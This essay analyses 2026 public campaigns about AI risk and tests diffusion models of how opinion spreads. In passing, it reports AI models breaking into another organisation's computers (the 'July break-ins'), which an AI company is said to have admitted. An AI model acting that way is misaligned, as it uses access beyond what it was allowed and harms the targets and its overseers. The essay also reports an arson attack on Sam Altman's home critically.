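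AI companies spend far more on creators to sell products. Microsoft and Google have paid individual creators $400,000 to $600,000 for partnerships lasting several months, according to Mint's *Tech giants offer up to $600,000 to promote AI*. Some creators refuse such deals, including Jack Lepiarz, a Renaissance fair performer with more than 7 million followers, who says AI will make it harder for ordinary people to earn a living. Others fear a backlash from their audiences. Chatbot advertisements might make AI seem more familiar and less threatening, even though they don't argue about regulation.

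Neither side has published the simplest test of its videos, a survey experiment with a follow-up a month later.

### Legislators, protesters and churches

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, appeals directly to legislators. Its head, Miotti, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that it has shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. On September 8, 2026, Alex Sobel, a member of the British Parliament, introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in Britain and commit the government to seeking an international ban. Coxon resigned the same day, so the bill can't have been a response to the outcry over him. Bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's support.

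When a group briefs legislators, nobody can currently tell whether the briefings changed their minds or whether those legislators already agreed. The group could find out with almost no extra work or money. It could approach offices in random order, then check halfway through whether the legislators it had already met were more likely to back a bill than those still on the list.

Protests have been small. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people rallied outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The protesters were mostly men and nearly all white. Some people who worry about AI argue that tiny protests make the cause look fringe. Supporters reply that small protests build an organization that can act after a shock, as the environmental movement did in Germany when the Fukushima nuclear accident set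 off mass protests. The July break-ins and Coxon's resignation were shocks of that kind, so comparing turnout that fall with turnout in March would be a fair test of this reply.

Appeals by churches are the least studied. Pope Leo's encyclical on AI reached Catholics worldwide, at least through the news. The Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did labor unions, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the protest group PauseAI. Such an unusual alliance could give a cue to people who distrust the AI safety movement. But an organization's members may never hear of a declaration it signs. Surveys of churchgoers before and after a sermon on AI would be better evidence of whether church appeals change opinions than additional signatures would.

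### Money in the midterms

Two political networks with opposite aims fought over AI in the 2026 elections, and both claimed success. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results. (This Public First is not the polling company of the same name.)

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter rules | Light federal rules |
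| Backers | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and others | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman and others |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who were likely to win without its help, so its higher success rate isn't evidence that its money worked better.

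The two networks backed opposite sides in the New York primary of Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. The spending against him may have hurt him, but his supporters spent more, so being outspent can't explain his loss. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, the architects of Colorado's and California's AI laws, won their House races with Public First's help.

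White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts the AI and cryptocurrency industries' spending together. The side they backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election. But more than $64 million of the $74.7 million they spent on losing sides was cryptocurrency money in the Ohio Senate race. AI groups spent only about $7 million in the nine races, and almost $1 million of that came from Public First, which had backed the losing Republican in an Alabama House race during his primary. So although White's count is good evidence that cryptocurrency money failed in Ohio, it is weak evidence about how well AI money worked.

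The industry's most embarrassing loss was Darline Graham's in South Carolina, a state that, as Miller and colleagues note, Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. But Republicans also lost the Senate races in Kansas and Iowa, where AI groups had spent only $81,000 and $171,000, so Graham might have lost even without the industry's money.

Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

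### Opposition to data centers

Local opponents of data centers had more success than anyone campaigning about superintelligence. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and approved new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported that 77 percent of voters across all the measures took the restrictive side.

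The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) overstates the results. Many measures only cap a facility's electricity use, typically at 25 megawatts, or pause approvals for a period such as 180 days. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a requirement for public hearings. But outright bans did as well as the milder measures where they were on the ballot. Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, approved bans with 76 and 77 percent of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

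These places weren't typical, since residents had put more than half of the measures on the ballot. But the margins match a national survey in August, in which 75 percent of respondents opposed data centers in their own communities.

The industry argued back. Build American AI, which had about $50 million in cash, announced a campaign for data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin at the end of August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Opponents, who have an interest in looking like underdogs, say companies and their allies outspent them by about 100 to 1. Every local measure in those three states still passed, though the advertising may have narrowed the margins.

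A visible cost is one likely reason. Jamil Davis, who organizes for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said that when he asked people on their doorsteps about their problems, they brought up data centers and utility bills almost every time. He didn't need to persuade them that the problem existed. The canvassers were also local, but nobody can say how much that added, because the visible cost was present at the same time.

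Residents also had an obvious remedy, because they could vote for a limit that their local government could enforce. A person who fears superintelligence has no such measure on her ballot, and her town couldn't enforce one. Campaigners on extinction risk could recruit neighbors as messengers, but they can't point to an effect on electricity bills or offer a remedy through the town council.

The new limits are binding law, but they regulate buildings, not how developers test or release models, and a company can avoid them by building in another county. National Law Review predicts that the limits will make existing and fully approved data centers more valuable, so some of the companies that voters wanted to punish may profit.

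### Did company norms change?

In September 2026, company heads said things that safety advocates had wanted to hear for years. Amodei called for a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned, and six companies signed the White House accord later that month.

The timing suggests that public pressure mattered, and Miotti writes that the company heads "seized the moment." But Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that the risks required more prudence, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. That would fit a response to the July break-ins better than a response to a week of outcry, though he would have reason to present the decision as his own whether or not public pressure influenced it.

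Several other explanations fit the same events. Employees of AI companies had already called for tools to slow development in their open letter that July, and companies may have feared losing the researchers they need to stay ahead. A slowdown that binds every company also benefits the one in the lead. Executives may also have feared stricter laws after the midterms and wanted to help write milder rules first.

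Public attention could also have worked without changing what any company head wanted. Suppose each of them wanted to slow down but feared that saying so alone would drive away investors. When a hundred million people are reading about the danger in the same week, the first to speak takes a smaller risk, and the others can follow. The Future of Life Institute said its 2025 statement had a similar aim, to show people who opposed a rush to superintelligence how many others did too.

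A change of belief is the least likely explanation for the White House's role in the accord, because Trump had called the danger a hoax two weeks earlier. An election was five weeks away, and most voters wanted more safeguards. A voluntary agreement let him respond to them without asking Congress for a law.

The accord is a pledge. It becomes a norm when companies keep to it even at a disadvantage and expect their rivals to do the same, and an enforced norm when companies that break it lose something. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027. A company could meet the auditor requirement by hiring one who reads only the documents the company selects. Better evidence of a norm would be an auditor finding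 a fault in an unreleased model and the company then delaying its release while competitors went ahead.

The clearest case of norm enforcement so far came from inside OpenAI, though the norm concerned political donations rather than how to build AI. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give the same amount again. After the network helped defeat Bores, many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman backed out of the second donation.

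The same gap between words and practice exists among governments. In September, leaders at the United Nations also called for restraint. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls but asked for practical solutions.

### Criticisms of the campaigns

One criticism is that AI safety advocates have mostly talked to each other. The publication Transformer describes years of long blog posts and closed-door meetings, partly because advocates feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. In a survey about the field's mistakes, 17 prominent AI safety experts mainly complained that it was too theoretical and too insular. One of them, the researcher Daniel Filan, said "you might think that something was going wrong" if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

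Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a mass movement would make things worse. He argues that the AI safety field's main strengths are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could damage both. He adds that such a campaign might drop extinction risk in favor of causes that draw crowds, such as opposition to data centers. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will pass AI legislation in any case, and that the groups with organized voters will decide what is in it.

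The midterms partly support both McCoy and Leicht. As McCoy would expect, the candidates who won by attacking the industry were responding to voters rather than researchers. But as Leicht feared, the binding rules that voters approved were about electricity and land, and nothing in them would stop a company from training a dangerous model.

A more serious worry among critics is that alarm encourages violence, because someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone may conclude that burning down its offices is the lesser evil. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had written about extinction risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of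 violence, intimidation and harassment."

Some advocates have added to that worry. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the labs down.

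Defenders of public campaigns point out that climate activists have warned of catastrophe for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. They also argue that a movement gives angry people something lawful to do. Transformer found that many of those who cheered the attack online were outside the AI safety world and seemed to be angry at billionaires, so their anger might remain even if safety groups stopped speaking out. One attack is too little evidence to show whether warnings raise the risk of violence. The climate comparison offers some reassurance, but few climate activists say that a handful of companies could kill everyone within a few years. Advocates can at least control whether they describe violence as a reasonable response.

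The last criticism is that campaigners should focus on officials, because officials write the rules. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, thinks legislators now fear voters more than the industry's money. Donalds' support for state rules fits that view. But a determined minority can block a federal law much more easily than a majority can pass one. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats would need Republican votes for that, so a popular movement that appealed only to Democrats could help win elections and still fail to pass a law.

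## Diffusion models and how well they fit AI

No campaign can speak to everyone, so campaigners count on the people they reach to tell others. Diffusion models describe that spread mathematically. Companies use them to forecast sales, and epidemiologists use similar models to forecast infections. Diffusion models can't forecast opinion about AI yet because nobody has measured the inputs they need, but they can show how much a campaign's success depends on trust.

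### Rogers's account

The sociologist Everett Rogers drew on more than 500 studies of how new things catch on for his book *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). One of them followed Iowa farmers, who took more than ten years to switch to hybrid seed corn. In Rogers's model, a person learns that something exists, forms a view of it, decides whether to adopt it, tries it, and then looks for reassurance that the decision was right. A few people adopt first, most follow once they know others who have, and some hold out for years. The share of people who have adopted therefore follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off.

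Mass media can introduce an idea, but people follow others they know and trust when they decide whether to take it up, according to the surgeon Atul Gawande's summary of Rogers, quoted in Berkun's *Why Do Some Innovations Spread Slowly?* This is close to later versions of the two-step flow.

Rogers also listed five features that help an innovation spread: it has a clear advantage, fits people's values and habits, is simple, can be tried out, and has results people can see. A warning about superintelligence does badly on the last two, because nobody can try out the danger or see a disaster that precautions prevented.

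A health campaign in the Peruvian village of Los Molinos had the same problem. A health worker spent two years urging families to boil their drinking water and persuaded 11 of about 200. The villagers didn't connect dirty water with disease, and local custom reserved boiled water for the sick. Boiling water took effort, and families who did it couldn't see which illnesses they had avoided.

### The Bass equation

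Frank Bass, then at Purdue University, turned imitation into an equation. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, tested it on past sales of eleven products and used it to forecast sales of color televisions. The equation is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of people who have adopted, and dF/dt is how fast that share is growing. The influence of broadcasts, such as advertising and news, is p, and the influence of other people is q. The equation multiplies q by F because a person meets more adopters as the share grows. The last term, 1 − F, is the share who haven't adopted. When q is much larger than p, growth speeds up until almost half have adopted, then slows because fewer people remain to persuade.

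If nobody has adopted at the start, half will have done so at

t = ln(2 + q/p)/(p + q)

For a typical product, p is about 0.03 a year and q about 0.38, so reaching half takes 6.6 years. If the "product" were a belief about AI, and people trusted only a quarter of their contacts on that topic and the rest had no influence, q would fall to 0.095 and reaching half would take 13.1 years. This is only an illustration. Nobody has measured p or q for a belief about AI, and the quarter is invented because surveys have asked about friends' honesty rather than their judgment.

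| Years since the start | Share who have adopted, all contacts trusted | Share who have adopted, a quarter trusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 3% |
| 5 | 33% | 17% |
| 10 | 81% | 37% |
| 20 | more than 99% | 73% |

The two columns are almost the same after a year, so a campaigner who polled the public at that point couldn't tell whether the idea would reach four-fifths of the population within the decade or little more than a third.

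Broadcasts help more when people trust fewer of their contacts. Doubling p, the strength of broadcast influence, shortens the time to reach half the population from 6.6 to 4.8 years if people trust all their contacts, and from 13.1 to 8.2 years if they trust a quarter of them. But this assumes that they believe the broadcasts. If distrust also cut p to a quarter of its original value, the whole process would take four times as long as with full trust, and reaching half the population would take 26 years.

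The equation has a good record with products. *Diffusion of New Products*, a review that Bass co-wrote, describes the pattern as one that has recurred for many products in many countries, but the speed varies. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) compared 213 applications and related the equation's values to the kind of innovation and the country. So even a company launching a new refrigerator can't simply borrow the typical values, and they are less suited still to a belief about extinction, which has much less in common with earlier products.

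### When one source isn't enough

In a simple contagion, one contact is enough to pass something on. A person can catch a cold from one child, or learn a soccer score from one friend. In a complex contagion, a person needs confirmation from several contacts before adopting something.

*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) gives several reasons why people might wait for more than one of their contacts to adopt a belief or behavior before adopting it themselves. A surprising story is more credible when different people tell it. A protest seems more legitimate when friends take part, and emotions build in a crowd. Some actions are worth taking only if others join in. An AI company considering whether to slow down is in roughly this position.

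The number of sources matters here, and repetition by one source doesn't add to it. Someone who hears the same podcaster warn about AI in ten episodes has heard the warning from only one source. If she suspects him of exaggerating, the tenth episode won't do much to persuade her, but hearing the warning from her doctor and her brother-in-law might.

Suppose a person has ten contacts, and each has a one in five chance of being convinced that AI is dangerous. The table shows how likely she is to have enough contacts who are both convinced and trusted on the topic.

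| | She trusts all ten | She trusts each with a one in four chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one convinced, trusted contact | 89% | 40% |
| At least two | 62% | 9% |

In the first column, each contact has a 20 percent chance of counting. The chance that none of the ten counts is 0.8 to the tenth power, or 11 percent, which leaves an 89 percent chance that at least one does. In the second column, where trust is scarce, each contact's chance is only 5 percent. That cuts the chance that at least one contact counts to a little less than half of what it was, and the chance that at least two count to about a seventh. Scarce trust therefore hurts ideas that need a second contact's confirmation far more than ideas that don't.

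Scarce trust does the most damage early on, when few people are convinced. If only one contact in fifty is convinced, it cuts the chance of at least one confirmation from 18 to 5 percent, and the chance of at least two from 1.6 to 0.1 percent.

These figures assume that the contacts make up their minds independently. Real friends influence each other, so convinced people tend to cluster. This clustering helps a complex contagion spread within a circle of friends but makes it harder for the idea to reach people outside it.

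The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that acquaintances carry news farther than close friends do, because they link circles that otherwise don't mix. Centola and Macy agree about news but not about complex contagions, which people accept only after hearing from more than one person. They imagine people in a ring, each of whom knows the two nearest people on either side. A single tie across the ring lets a rumor jump to the far side. If people must hear something from two others before they accept it, the jump takes three ties between the same two neighborhoods. One person on the far side hears it through two of the ties and is convinced. A neighbor then hears it from that person and through the third tie, and is convinced too. If people need three confirmations, the jump takes six ties.

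Random ties almost never form this pattern. An AI researcher in San Francisco with one cousin in rural Ohio can get news of a warning to the cousin's town, but the cousin alone probably won't convince people there.

### Experiments on networks and minorities

Centola tested this on real people in an online health community that he built. According to MIT News, the 1,528 participants had anonymous profiles and "health buddies" with similar interests, and they got emails about what their buddies were doing. In some networks, a person's buddies were also buddies with each other, while in others the ties were random across the whole network.

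*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010) reports that joining a health forum spread farther and faster in clustered networks than in random ones, reaching about 54 percent of people compared with 38 percent. People were much more likely to join after several buddies had. If one buddy's example were enough, joining should have spread faster through the random ties.

Because Centola assigned people to networks, the gap can't come from like-minded people choosing each other as friends, which is the usual problem with studies of friends' influence. But a second buddy also meant a second email, and some people may have just needed a reminder. The participants were also strangers deciding whether to join a free forum. Someone deciding whether to believe that AI could kill everyone may want more confirmation than they did, or may need only one scientist she trusts completely.

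Other behavior seems to spread more easily. In a 2026 paper that Huynh and colleagues cite, Dorian Quelle and others attribute mass moves between social media platforms to simple contagion. That is a little surprising, because a platform is more useful when several friends already use it.

A second experiment, which Centola and three colleagues published in *Science* in 2018, tested how large a committed minority must be to change what everyone else does. The researchers put people into ten online groups of about 20 to 30. In each round, pairs of members saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. Both gained money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, people working for the researchers began to use a different one and never gave in. These people won over most of the group when they made up about a quarter of it or more, and failed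 when they made up less.

Campaigners like this result because a quarter sounds achievable. But members of these groups had no reason to care which name they settled on, and everyone gained by agreeing. An AI company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so it has a reason to hold out even when many others have slowed down. Beliefs about extinction also differ from the choice of a name, because nobody gets paid for matching a neighbor's belief. The 27 percent of voters in Jain's poll who thought extinction likely haven't converted everyone else. The minority in the experiment used its name at every opportunity, whereas a voter can believe in the danger for years without mentioning it.

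### Do influential people matter?

Rogers thought that the S-curve turns upward because opinion leaders adopt an innovation and tell others. Watts and Dodds (2007) point out in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* that the Bass equation produces the same curve even though everyone in it is alike, so an S-curve is not evidence that opinion leaders caused it.

Watts and Dodds simulated populations of 10,000 people. Each person influenced a few others, chosen at random, and switched to a new opinion once a large enough fraction of the people who influenced them had switched. This threshold averaged 18 percent in their main example. At exactly 18 percent, someone influenced by three people would switch after one of them did, but someone influenced by six would need two. They called the tenth of the population who influenced the most others "influentials." They converted one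 person, counted how many others followed, and repeated this many times with new networks.

Whether an opinion spread widely depended mostly on the network. If people had too few ties, the opinion couldn't get far, and if they had too many, one convert wasn't enough to sway anyone. Between these extremes, almost anybody could start a large cascade. When people influenced three others on average, an influential directly influenced about twice as many but started cascades that were barely larger. Watts and Dodds compare this to a forest fire, whose size nobody would attribute to the spark. A large cascade depended on whether enough easily influenced people were in contact with each other.

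They then tried assumptions that favor influentials. In one version, the most influential person swayed 119 others, about 40 times the average. When the networks in this version had barely enough ties for a cascade, the most influential tenth of people started cascades more than ten times as large as average, although they directly influenced only about six times as many people as average. In another version, opinions spread like a disease, so influential people were easier to convince. Even then, their advantage in cascade size was never greater than their advantage in the number of people they directly influenced.

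Watts and Dodds studied only personal influence, which is the most important limit on applying their results to AI. They deliberately left out newspaper columnists and television hosts such as Oprah Winfrey, and they thought popular bloggers were more like columnists than friends. Their results therefore don't show that Joe Rogan or President Trump has little effect on opinion about AI. In the Bass equation, the influence of a podcaster with millions of listeners belongs mostly in p, the coefficient for external influence. The results apply more directly to people such as a well-read brother-in-law, who may be no more likely than his relatives to start a cascade.

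Other researchers have included influentials in their models. *Market Entry and Diffusion*, a set of marketing notes, summarizes a 2007 model by Christophe Van den Bulte and Yogesh Joshi that divides buyers into influentials, who follow new developments, and imitators, who copy them. This model fitted the data better than the standard one, which treats all buyers as alike. The better fit is evidence that buyers differ, but more flexible models often fit better, and it is impossible to tell from sales figures alone who copied whom.

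Watts and Dodds call the importance of influentials an empirical question, which simulations can't settle. Their reasoning makes it harder to learn from one success. Jacob Coxon was little known before September 2026, as one would expect if the right conditions matter more than who starts an argument. But if a famous scientist had started the same argument, people would have credited the scientist's fame, even though the conditions could have been just as important.

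### How well the models fit AI

Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, then stayed about level. If people had been gradually passing this concern on to each other, it should have kept spreading. Pew found 52 percent again in 2026, but the Bass equation, starting from 52 percent in 2023 and using the typical values for products, gives about 80 percent. It gives 63 percent even if people trusted only a quarter of their contacts.

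Even if only about half of Americans were ever open to this concern, so that it had reached its ceiling, its growth looks much more like a broadcast shock, in which ChatGPT and the news about it reached nearly everyone within a few months, than like an S-curve. With that ceiling, the 37 percent who were concerned in 2021 were already about 70 percent of the way there, past the steepest part of the curve, and growth should have slowed from then on. Instead, concern rose by 1 point in the first year and 14 in the next.

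Yearly surveys can't rule out a brief burst of conversation. If people talked a lot about ChatGPT in early 2023 and then made up their minds, Pew would have recorded the same jump. Pew's figures are good evidence against slow diffusion over several years, but weaker evidence about what happened within those months.

Attention to AI doesn't follow an S-curve either. Huynh and colleagues tracked Bluesky posts about five families of AI models. Mentions of four of them rose around particular events and then fell back, while mentions of Claude rose in early 2026 and stayed high. The Bass equation can't produce a fall because adoption in it is permanent. That is reasonable for refrigerators, but people stop thinking about a news story within days.

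In a diffusion model of AI opinion, the choice of what to model matters more than the shape of the curve. Most people already tell pollsters they think AI is likely to escape human control, but few count it among their top issues. The model would therefore need to track how many people treat the issue as a priority or act on it.

Salience is hard to fit into diffusion models. A voter who moves AI into her top two issues has to move another issue out, whereas a household can buy a television without giving up its refrigerator. A month later, she may replace AI with the cost of groceries.

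Some actions should spread as simple contagions and others as complex ones. Voting is private, so one neighbor with a high electricity bill may be enough to persuade a voter to approve a limit on data centers. Protesting is public, and the same voter may not want to stand outside Anthropic's office without friends. The second worked example therefore fits protests much better than votes, and campaigners with few trusted messengers may find it easier to win votes than to get people to protest.

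Messages that oppose concern about AI, such as claims that the danger is a hoax, also spread, but the Bass equation includes only people who have adopted and people who haven't yet. It also uses a single F, the share who have adopted, so it can't show that concern has fallen among Republicans since 2023 and risen among Democrats. Centola and Macy allow for opposition by setting some thresholds as a fraction of a person's contacts, so that each skeptic makes persuasion harder. For example, someone who needs a fifth of her contacts to agree needs two if she has ten contacts and ten if she has fifty.

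Another approach treats each person's opinion as a number that they average with other people's. In *Opinion Dynamics in Two-Step Process*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built a model in which opinion leaders average their initial view with the news, and ordinary people average their initial view with those of the leaders and each other.

Suppose worry about AI runs from 0 (unworried) to 1 (terrified), and everyone starts at 0.2. The news averages 0.8, and opinion leaders give it as much weight as their first view, so the leaders move to 0.5. If ordinary people give 50 percent of the weight to their own first view, 30 percent to each other and 20 percent to the leaders, they settle at 0.29. If half the news becomes completely reassuring (0), the average falls to 0.4 and ordinary people settle at 0.23, close to where they began.

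This model handles disagreement better than the Bass equation, but Wang and colleagues assume that ordinary people never hear the news directly and that leaders don't influence each other. Both assumptions fit AI badly, since many people saw Coxon's first post for themselves and the heads of rival companies publicly endorsed Dario Amodei's essay.

An event can also take the place of a confirmation from a contact. In the second worked example, a person who trusts a quarter of her contacts has a 9 percent chance of getting two confirmations from them. If she reads that an AI company has admitted its models broke into another organization's computers, and counts that as one confirmation, she needs only one more from her contacts, and the chance rises to 40 percent. A single event could do this for millions of people at once without anyone becoming more trusted, but only for people who hear about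 it.

The models fit safety norms least well. Rogers distinguished choices that each person makes freely from decisions that someone in authority makes for everyone. Farmers decided individually whether to plant hybrid corn. The six companies in the White House accord agreed to the same deadline for hiring outside auditors, and if Congress required audits, every company would have to adopt them on the same day. Diffusion could still matter earlier, when legislators decide whether to support such a requirement.

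### Data that would test the models

Researchers would need to interview the same people every few months, along with the friends they talk to about AI. They should ask each person separately about belief, salience and action, and about which friends that person trusts on AI. If concern about AI spreads as a simple contagion, the first convinced friend should make the largest difference. If it spreads as a complex contagion, little should change until a second or third friend is convinced. The researchers would also have to record friends who dismiss the danger, and ask people whether they have returned to their earlier views.

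Friends often resemble each other, so even this survey couldn't prove that one had persuaded another, but an experiment could. Researchers could recruit several hundred churches or clubs and map who talks to whom. They would brief three members who share many of the same friends in a third of the groups, three members with few friends in common in another third, and nobody in the rest. Three months later they would interview the members who hadn't been briefed. A simple contagion should spread farther from the three with few friends in common, because together they know more people, whereas a complex one should spread farther from the three with shared friends, because more people would hear the same thing from two or three of them.

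To separate the effect of events from the effect of conversation, a pollster could interview a few hundred new people every day, so that some interviews fall just before any major event. If concern rises equally among people who have discussed the event and people who have only seen the news, conversation is probably adding little. If concern rises later and mostly among people with worried friends, word of mouth is a better explanation.

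For safety norms, the best data would come from AI developers outside the White House accord. Researchers could record when each one first hires an outside auditor and whether it was required to. Diffusion models may describe this adoption fairly well if smaller developers follow one by one after seeing rivals or customers do it, but there will be no adoption curve to fit if they all wait for a law and then comply in the same month.
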